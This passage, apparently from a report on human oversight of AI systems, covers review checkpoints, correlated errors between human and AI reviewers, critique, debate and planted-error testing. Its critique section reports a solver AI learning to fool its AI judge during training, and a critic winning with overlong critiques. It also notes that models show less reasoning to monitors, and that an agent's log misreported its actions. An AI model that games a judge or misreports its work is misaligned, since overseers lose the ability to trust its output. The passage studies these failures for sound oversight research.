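The timing of a review affects *L*, the loss it can avoid. Suppose an AI is about to email a patient's records to the wrong address. A reviewer who stops the email avoids the whole loss of 10,000. If she sees it an hour after it is sent, perhaps she can reduce the loss by 500. The expected benefit is then 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8, less than the 20 that the review costs. By contrast, if anyone can undo an edit to a draft, the edit may not need a review beforehand.

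This is the case for putting checkpoints just before steps that are hard to reverse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) applies this to several kinds of agent. An agent filling in a web form should ask for approval before submitting the form, not at every click. Before buying a plane ticket, an agent should show the customer the exact itinerary, price, travellers and restrictions, because "shall I proceed?" doesn't give the customer enough information. The usual checkpoint for a coding agent is when its changes join the shared code, which is too late if the agent's tests have already sent data to an outside service.

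Shi and DiFranzo describe a "reduced-supervision paradox": agents are useful because people don't have to watch every step, but the less people watch, the more depends on the permissions, records and checkpoints around the agent. They examined 63 publications about agents, including research papers and technical documents, to see how much the public can learn about these safeguards.

| Feature | Clearly described in | Partly described in |
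|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| Where checkpoints come | 6 | 40 |
| How to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

Many of the publications mention human review without explaining when it happens. A detailed record helps a developer find out why an agent cancelled a traveller's booking, but it doesn't prevent the cancellation or show the traveller how to reverse it.

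The audit covers only what publications describe, so the systems may have controls that nobody wrote about. One person did most of the coding, and no second coder checked it independently. The researchers chose detailed publications instead of a representative sample, and many were research papers on topics other than oversight.

### Can people check an agent's work afterwards?

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who leave an agent to work and come back to check the result. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that browses the web.

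One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the users noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants found the agent's step-by-step record long and repetitive.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because a plan can be sensible even when one of its steps is carried out badly.

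In the last study, participants used either the ordinary record or a new display built around the checklist. Those who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference that could easily be chance. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right ones. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

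In terms of the review rule, the display seems to have reduced *c* and perhaps *f*, but not to have raised *d*. Participants may have been more confident because the checklist repeated the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. The study was very small, half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers prepared the displays by hand, so it can't show how large these effects would be in ordinary use. It does suggest that a display can make review faster without making it better.

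### Routing changes the person

Even the newer deferral systems mostly measure a person's skill and assign work accordingly. They allow for a temporary drop in performance, but not for the skill a radiologist may lose when she stops reading ordinary scans because the AI is better at them. If she does get worse at reading them, the case for sending them to the AI becomes even stronger.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this kind of loop. Let *s* be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and *q* the share of tasks they hand to an AI whose skill is *A*. The two change over time as follows:

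rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) − *D·q·s*]

rate of change of *q* = *k·q*(1 − *q*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *A*)²]

In the first equation, people gain skill by doing tasks themselves and lose it by handing tasks over, and *D* sets the strength of the loss. In the second, they hand over more tasks whenever the AI is better than they are, and *k* sets how fast they adjust.

If *q* never changes, skill settles at a single level. With *D* = 2, someone who always hands over 30% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 2 × 0.3) = 0.54, wherever they started. If *q* responds to performance, the person either ends up highly skilled and hands over nothing, or loses the skill and hands over everything. Two people who start out almost the same can end up at opposite extremes. Beginners are especially likely to end up with low skill, because even modest reliance can lead them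 there.

A better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely, because more people start out worse than the AI. It also makes the early gains last longer, so there is less sign of trouble. Huang and Vishnoi show that someone who uses the AI can do better at first but worse in the long run than if they had never used it.

That last result depends partly on the model's assumption that anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect, which no radiologist does. The model also isn't fitted to data, and the evidence on whether AI erodes skill is still thin and conflicting. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes measuring how past assistance affects how well people decide without it, which would help show whether the loop is real. A deferral system could also count practice as a benefit of sending someone a case. *Intelligent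 AI Delegation* (2026) suggests routing tasks to junior staff partly according to what they are ready to learn.

### Who chooses the numbers?

Every rule in this section depends on a judgement about what matters. The basic deferral objective counts all mistakes equally, so missing a fatal bleed is as bad as a false alarm. The review rule can weight the two differently, but someone has to choose *L* and *M*. Suppose a hospital counts only its own legal costs and sets *L* at 1,000 instead of 10,000, where the patient might have chosen a very different number. The expected benefit of a review then falls from 160 to 16, which is too little to justify a review under the rule.

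The papers on deferral usually take such costs as given. Their methods also need a right answer to compare with, which isn't always available. In the aquarium task, some users wanted the average ticket price and others the highest, but they realised this only after seeing that prices varied by day. The writer's taste has drifted towards her assistant's style, so a deferral system that learned from her recent choices would rate the assistant as usually right.

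Shared control offers a rare example of letting users set the rule. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, gave 24 people a dial that set how much a robot arm helped them. In a separate test with fixed settings, more help led to shorter, more efficient movements, but people felt less in control. When they could choose, the average setting was at or near an equal split in 54% of trials. However, the dial started at an equal split and users didn't move it during the task in two thirds of trials, so whoever chose the starting position may have had more influence than the users did.

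A user also can't object to a rule she doesn't know about. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that systems which often override people without a clear reason frustrate them and erode their trust. The same could happen to a radiologist who notices that she no longer receives certain scans but doesn't know that software has rated her as unreliable in the afternoons. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such ratings to monitor individual workers, and say that experts should still be able to override the system.

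### When the AI directs the person

In the arrangements described so far, the person decides or reviews while the AI does much of the work. Sometimes, though, an AI agent runs the task and calls on people for what it can't do itself. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes agents that use people as sensors. An insurer's agent asks a driver to photograph a damaged car, and a medical agent asks a junior doctor to check whether a patient's legs are swollen. Through a company called RentAHuman, agents can hire people not only to observe, such as by photographing a building, but also to do physical tasks, such as putting up signs.

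Bhatt's essay distinguishes a clinician who approves a treatment plan, and so exercises authority, from one whom an agent asks only whether the patient has a fever. The second clinician is in the loop because the agent can't continue without her, but she doesn't supervise anything. The agent is the supervisor by Bryant's definition, because it monitors the task and directs her. This arrangement resembles the pattern Bryant describes, in which technology dominates and people become docile and dependent. Bhatt's essay is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how common the arrangement is.

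Someone an agent asks for help may be unable to judge what she is helping with. For example, an agent might pay one worker to photograph the back door of a shop and another to note when the staff leave. Each request looks harmless, and only someone who sees both has reason to worry. Supervision therefore has to cover the agent's requests as a whole. Bhatt proposes that agents log whom they asked, what they asked and what they did with the answer, and that auditors be able to inspect the log.

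He also wants to limit how many requests an agent can make in an hour. The review rule helps explain why. If an agent gives no weight to people's time, *c* is 0, and with the earlier numbers it will ask for a check whenever the chance of an error is above 0.25%, instead of 0.5%. The people whose time it takes may never have agreed to this. One user's agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, and an employee had to answer each call. People who get too many requests may also start answering carelessly, which can make the agent confident in wrong answers.

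Bhatt argues that people working for an agent should know that an AI is directing them, be paid a minimum rate and be free to refuse unsafe or intrusive tasks. He would also keep developers accountable when an agent asks someone to confirm a decision, so that clicking "yes" doesn't shift the blame to that person. These measures would protect workers, but they wouldn't by themselves give them control over the task. For that, the junior doctor would need to know why the agent is asking about the patient's legs, and have a way to report that the patient also seems confused, which the agent didn't ask about. She would also need the power to stop the agent from acting on her answer until someone has looked into it.

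## Can a second reviewer give an independent check?

An outside overseer is useful to the extent that she catches what the pair has missed. This depends on how good she is and on whether she tends to make mistakes on the same cases as the pair.

### How often do two readers miss the same thing?

In the running example, the radiologist misses 15% of haemorrhages and the AI misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 1.5% of haemorrhages (0.10 × 0.15). But two readers' misses are rarely independent, because a tiny bleed is hard for anyone to see.

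To allow for this, score each reader 1 for a miss and 0 for a find. If their chances of a miss are *p* and *q*, the scores have standard deviations of √[*p*(1 − *p*)] and √[*q*(1 − *q*)]. Their covariance is the chance that both miss, minus *pq*. Their correlation, *r*, is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. It follows that

chance that both miss = *pq* + *r* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)].

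*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two AI models that accept the same false claim. In the haemorrhage example the square root is about 0.107, so a correlation of 0.5 adds about 5.4 percentage points, and both readers miss about 6.9%.

| Correlation of misses | Missed by both, per 100 haemorrhages | AI misses that the radiologist catches |
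|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.79 (the highest possible) | 10 | 0 |

The radiologist is equally accurate in every row. These are also best cases, because they assume the pair reports every bleed that either finds.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5, and a senior radiologist who misses 10% of haemorrhages on her own reads every scan that the pair has cleared. About 6.9 of every 100 haemorrhages reach her. If her misses are independent of the pair's, she finds about 6.2 of them. If her misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the pair's, she finds about 2.4. If she relies on an identical copy of the pair's AI, she finds none, because the AI has already missed them all.

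Seeing someone else's answer first can also make errors overlap. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a test in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a similar effect among 1,894 forecasters. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters from different teams. Forecasters who shared only their training were not wrong together unusually often. People may not have joined teams at random, but the result suggests that a second radiologist can follow the same protocol as the first and still give an independent check if she doesn't see the first reading.

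*Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated this with existing judgements from ten datasets. The procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

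The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who had received its advice stuck to their own correct answer 80% of the time. The procedure also leaves cases where the first person and the AI agree unchecked, including all 6.9 bleeds that both miss in the haemorrhage example.

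### How alike are the mistakes of different AI systems?

If a hospital uses a different company's AI for the second reading, the two systems may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

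Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such overlap weakens a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By a standard formula, *n* judges with an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent ones, so these nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. The panel was only slightly more accurate than its best member, at 72.0% against 71.8%.

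Voting can even reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often chose a wrong answer that many models shared.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. Part of this comes from the questions, since a surprising outcome makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction. But Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

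AI reviewers can still find problems that a human panel misses. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 research papers. When criticisms from two AI reviewers were paired, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, which may have led them all to the most obvious problems. But 26% of the AI criticisms made points that no human reviewer had raised, and most of those were correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore seems to bring more variety than adding a second or third.

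Many of these tests used models at least a year old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes may have fallen even if the overlap has grown.

### Does AI make people's judgements more alike?

If people who use the same AI come to think alike, a second reviewer may be less independent than she seems. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but people who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected them to move further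 apart.

On tasks with a right answer, the AI also made people more accurate, so some of this convergence was towards the truth. An overseer has more reason to worry about people converging on the same mistakes, and the evidence on that is mixed. Spiro looked for AI influence in human forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared. The forecasts moved in the direction AI models would have predicted, but no more than new information could explain. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

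Two other studies suggest that AI doesn't always make people's thinking more uniform. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found that programming contest entries had become more alike in the wording of their code but not in their approach to the problem. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who diagnosed cancer with AI help shared fewer errors than people without it, possibly because the AI corrected the mistakes that most people tend to make. If so, the remaining mistakes may include the AI's own.

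### Critique

Scalable oversight is the use of AI to help people judge work that is too long, too technical or too far outside their expertise for them to judge alone. Researchers often test it with a weaker AI in place of the human judge.

In critique, one AI does the work, another describes any flaws it finds, and the judge reads the work and the critique before accepting or rejecting the work. The judge only needs to recognise a flaw that the second AI has pointed out, without having to find it first.

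Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this procedure to train an AI on mathematics problems. The AI wrote a solution, a copy of it wrote a critique, and a weaker AI voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and held up much better as training continued. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. But the critic could fool the judge too. With no word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped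 this but left less room to explain a subtle flaw.

How an AI presents its help also affects people's accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in AI-written sentences with different kinds of AI help. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when the AI showed them only search results and quotations. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people were less accurate than they were without help.

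When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy. The fullest form of assistance, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Critique fails if the critic overlooks the flaw that matters. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to choose between two experiment designs that differed only by one planted flaw. The models often chose wrongly, and the order of the designs affected their choice. Reviewers also have less to inspect because recent frontier models show less of their reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) and Wang and colleagues' *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026).

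### Debate

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Proponents hope that each AI will expose the other's errors, and that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on scientific topics that most people know little about. The procedure had four steps:

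1. The judge chose between two statements, one true and one false.
2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement.
3. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word.
4. The judge read the debate and chose again.

The five experiments included 507 people. Among those who judged alone after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, each person questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which could be true or false, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is encouraging, but 57.6% is only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started unusually low, so some of its gain may be a return to the average.

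Combining people's separate votes after a debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting groups discuss the debate added nothing. So a hospital with two spare reviewers might do better to collect their opinions separately than to hold a meeting.

Weaker AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Any organisation that plans to replace human judges with cheap models would need to test those models first.

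Hearing a debate is probably safer than hearing one side. *Confirmation bias* describes an earlier study in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advocates and became less accurate as a result. But hearing both sides doesn't always help. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, people did about as well with a one-round debate as they did without assistance.

### Breaking a task into parts

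The third procedure breaks a hard task into smaller ones that a person can judge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answer them and rate its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the AI then combined all the answers.

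On the questions where the AI was least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required a search. It lowered accuracy by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions and made no difference in detecting deception. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions in total.

The failure on deception shows how the procedure can go wrong. When people had to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation that included gardening advice, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was being deceptive. Someone could have answered every subtask correctly without considering the main question.

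*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that some parts of a hard task may still need difficult judgements, such as how much weight one experiment deserves. Errors in different parts may also be correlated. Suppose three experiments support a claim that an AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. All three would be misleading one time in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but it could be one time in ten if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption.

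### When the system has already shaped the judge

All three procedures need a judge whose standards don't come from the system under review. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues kept their AI judge fixed during training, so the solver could exploit the judge's weaknesses but couldn't change its standards. The standards of a person who works with an AI every day may change.

Suppose the senior radiologist has used the same AI as the pair and learned to treat unmarked regions as safe. A critique by that AI is unlikely to mention the bleed it failed to mark. If the AI splits the review into parts, they may cover only the regions it marked. Debate is more promising because one side could win by pointing to the unmarked region, but only if it detects the bleed and she takes the argument seriously.

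Carro and colleagues tested how a judge's existing beliefs affect debate by first giving AI judges a true or false belief about the topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 started with a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after it read the debate, although one side had argued for the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given false beliefs, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Telling a model to hold a belief only crudely approximates years of influence on a person. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges and found that debate about COVID-19 claims worked better than a single advocate, but that people who already held mainstream beliefs benefited most.

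The problem is worse when the system has changed what the judge values. Suppose the writer's editor has used the same assistant for a year and has also come to prefer its smooth style. In a debate over two drafts, the side defending the smoother one starts with an advantage. Both sides will do best by appealing to the editor's current taste, and they can do so without saying anything false.

### Who oversees the overseer?

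The senior radiologist probably uses AI as well. The oversight layer in Gaube and colleagues' hospital example includes software that flags possible misdiagnoses. If she and this software work closely enough, they are an augmented agent too, and someone else should supervise them, perhaps with the help of a third AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a similar regress in chains of delegation. If A gives B a task and B gives part of it to C, B has to check C's work and A has to rely on B's checking.

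Adding more levels of review has limited value if they all tend to fail on the same cases. By Kohli's formula, with an average correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.391). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of nested oversight, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones in stages. In those tests, every method succeeded less often as the system at the end of the chain grew stronger.

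To end the regress, an overseer needs a check that doesn't depend on the AI under review. Several candidates exist, but each works for only some tasks.

**Diverse tools** are the easiest to add. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a model from a different family detected errors on general-knowledge questions as well as a much stronger model did. Gorbett and colleagues found less benefit when pairs of models judged whether claims were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

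The haemorrhage formula helps explain this. If the correlation between the radiologist's misses and the AI's falls from 0.36 to 0.26, the share of haemorrhages that both miss falls from 5.4% to 4.3%. But if the hospital achieves this by switching to an AI that misses 15% instead of 10%, the share rises to 5.6%, because the AI's extra misses outweigh the benefit of the lower correlation.

**Reviewers who work unaided** avoid the AI's direct influence, but may have trouble with the same cases. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI was wrong on about 31% of questions. On 8.9% of all questions, the AI was wrong and people working without it were right, so they could have corrected about 29% of its errors. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might do better. A reviewer who has learned to read scans with AI is also not fully independent when she temporarily works without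 it.

**Formal proof** can remove the need to trust the AI or the reviewer about each step of the reasoning, because a simple program can check the steps. A hospital could ask for a proof that its dosing software never exceeds a set maximum dose. But someone still has to decide whether that maximum is right, and no proof can show that a grey patch on a scan is blood.

Simpler logical checks can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. If both reject the true claim and accept the false one, they also share errors, but this check doesn't detect them.

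**Outcomes in the world** are often the best final check, because whether a patient had a bleed doesn't depend on what anyone believed about the scan. If the hospital follows up 300 randomly chosen patients whose scans the pair cleared and finds that none had a bleed, it can be about 95% confident that the pair misses a bleed in fewer than 1% of the patients it clears. The follow-up must be thorough enough to find bleeds that the pair missed, and must not rely on the same AI. It will also come too late for some patients.

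The writer has no comparable follow-up, but a reader who knows her earlier work and has never used the assistant could tell her whether the new drafts sound like her.

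## What keeps people able to supervise?

An outside check often comes late and misses some mistakes. The radiologist sees each scan on the day, so it still matters whether she can find what the AI has missed. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures that could help, some for developers, who build the AI, and others for deployers, the organisations that use it. The list draws on decades of research on automation, but they tested none of the measures, and the evidence from elsewhere is uneven.

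| Practice | Closest test so far |
|---|---|
| Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer | Randomised trial with clinicians |
| Questions before consequential steps | Experiment with writing tasks |
| Displays of what an agent has done | Very small user studies |
| Planted errors | Years of use at airports, and laboratory experiments |
| Regular practice without the machine | Simulator tests of airline pilots |
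| Rotation and time limits | Records of airport screeners |
| An AI that asks first or states its uncertainty | Experiments with learners and on single decisions |
| Agent charters and decisions held in escrow | None |

### Judging first

The radiologist could write down her own reading before the AI shows its marks. This should protect her from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also leaves a record, which an overseer needs to measure reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that someone who agrees with an AI might have reached the same answer without it. For numerical judgements, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the AI's answer as a share of the gap between that answer and their own first one. If she first estimates that a bleed is 10 millimetres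 wide, the AI estimates 20 and she settles on 16, the weight is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

In the trial with 70 clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate*, judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion did not improve overall performance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who judged first scored about 9 points lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first, a statistically significant difference. They also took about a minute longer per case, though this could be chance. But the AI was very accurate, so seeing its opinion first mostly meant seeing good advice. A procedure that protects people from an AI's errors can lower the average score when errors are rare. The trial did not measure how many errors each group caught.

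The transcripts also suggested that the clinician's answer influenced the AI, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering that answer. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should get the AI's answer before showing it the clinician's.

A first judgement helps only if the person is prepared to stand by it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants disagreed with an AI 206 times. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had little confidence in their own, and 36% of the time when they were very confident. Asking for a first judgement will also fail if a busy reviewer types in anything just to see the AI's answer.

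### Friction at important steps

Software can also make people stop and think before they approve something. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments, and requiring a check before an agent does anything consequential.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such questions with 214 people doing writing tasks. An AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. Others answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a step were different, and the rest answered both kinds or neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both kinds was no better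 and may have been worse. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose its prompts by user ratings would probably choose the less effective ones.

Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT's business school, proposes a different kind of friction. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's description of his white paper, he starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a person has competing interests. A finance chief preparing for an earnings call may want to challenge every assumption. But at midnight the same person just wants to get through 17 open decisions, and an agent told to "clear the queue" acts on that wish.

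Schrage's remedy has two parts. An Agent Charter specifies which of the person's interests the agent may represent, what it may decide alone and what it must pass to a human. Reflective Escrow holds a proposed decision and the reasoning behind it until someone has reviewed them. The charter resembles the agenda in anticipatory oversight, but adds the question of which version of the person the agent is working for.

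Nobody has tested either part. One weakness is that the finance chief could open the escrow at midnight and release all 17 decisions. A charter rule against releasing anything before morning could prevent this, but it would delay the decisions by a night.

### Seeing what the agent has done

Someone who returns to an agent after an hour needs to recover situation awareness, an understanding of what is going on. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. They also suggest having software check whatever needs no judgement and compare the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions.

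That last comparison matters because a display can repeat the agent's mistakes. The checklist display described earlier saved time but did not help people catch more wrong answers. In another test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a user ordering food through an agent believed its log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two. Showing the basket itself would have been more useful. The researchers also suggest showing what an agent looked for and did not find, which a record of its actions tends to leave out.

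Displays also affect what people think their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with experience of marking to oversee an AI that had graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found frustrating and inefficient. One said the layout had made them fall back into old marking habits. Some felt useless or bored. One participant, who concentrated on catching AI errors that would make a student fail, had a better experience than the rest.

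The participants then designed their own displays on paper. They grouped the tests so that reviewers could start with important ones, such as borderline fails. Two groups left out the "accept" button for each test, so that nobody would feel obliged to re-mark them all. Faas and colleagues drew 12 design considerations, including a clear role, varied work and contact with other overseers, from these ideas and from research on what makes work satisfying. They have not tested whether displays designed this way help people catch more errors.

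These designs conflict with judging first, since the participants found it impractical to mark every answer before looking at the AI's mark. One compromise is to judge first on a random sample and review the rest selectively.

### Planted errors

An employer can measure vigilance by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into the scans of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted.

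*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests.

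Suppose a radiologist's hospital plants 20 errors in the AI's reports and she catches 12. Her estimated detection rate, *p*, is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%. To find the uncertainty, a standard method (the Wilson interval) uses the number of planted errors, *n*, and a constant, *z*, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

centre = (*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*) = 0.584

margin = *z* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*) = 0.197

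The interval therefore runs from about 39% to 78%, so she might miss most errors or catch more than three quarters of them. If she had caught 120 of 200 errors, the estimate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to 53% to 67%.

Small tests are especially misleading when managers use them to track changes or compare people. If her true rate stays at 60% and she takes a 20-error test every month, she will catch nine or fewer, or 15 or more, in about one month out of four. Her manager would see sharp drops and recoveries even though her true rate hadn't changed. Among ten reviewers with a true rate of 60%, there is a 44% chance that at least one will catch eight or fewer and look incompetent.

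Buser and colleagues measured the same problem as reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill. Reaching 0.7, the usual minimum, took about 100 planted images per screener. By the formula they used, 20 images would give about 0.32, so roughly two thirds of the variation in scores would be luck. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that took 214 images on average. A reviewer who checks 200 reports a day, 3% of them with planted errors, would need about 36 working days to see 214 planted errors.

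If planted errors are easier or harder to catch than the AI's real ones, planting more of them only narrows the interval around the wrong catch rate. Suppose the radiologist catches 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. If two thirds of the planted errors are obvious, she will catch 60% of them on average. But if only a quarter of the AI's real errors are obvious, she will catch 35% of those (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20).

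Planted errors are likely to be easier to catch than real ones, because somebody has to think of them, and the errors that are easiest to think of are often easy to see. At the airport, screeners caught 79% of items in the covert tests but a higher share of planted images. Screeners rated such images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), and according to Buser and colleagues about a third looked unrealistic. Screeners may also learn to recognise images that the software uses repeatedly. Average scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

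A hospital could make the test more realistic by using old scans on which the AI missed a bleed that doctors later confirmed. It should also mix in correct reports, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. It has to remove the planted cases before anyone bases a patient's treatment on them.

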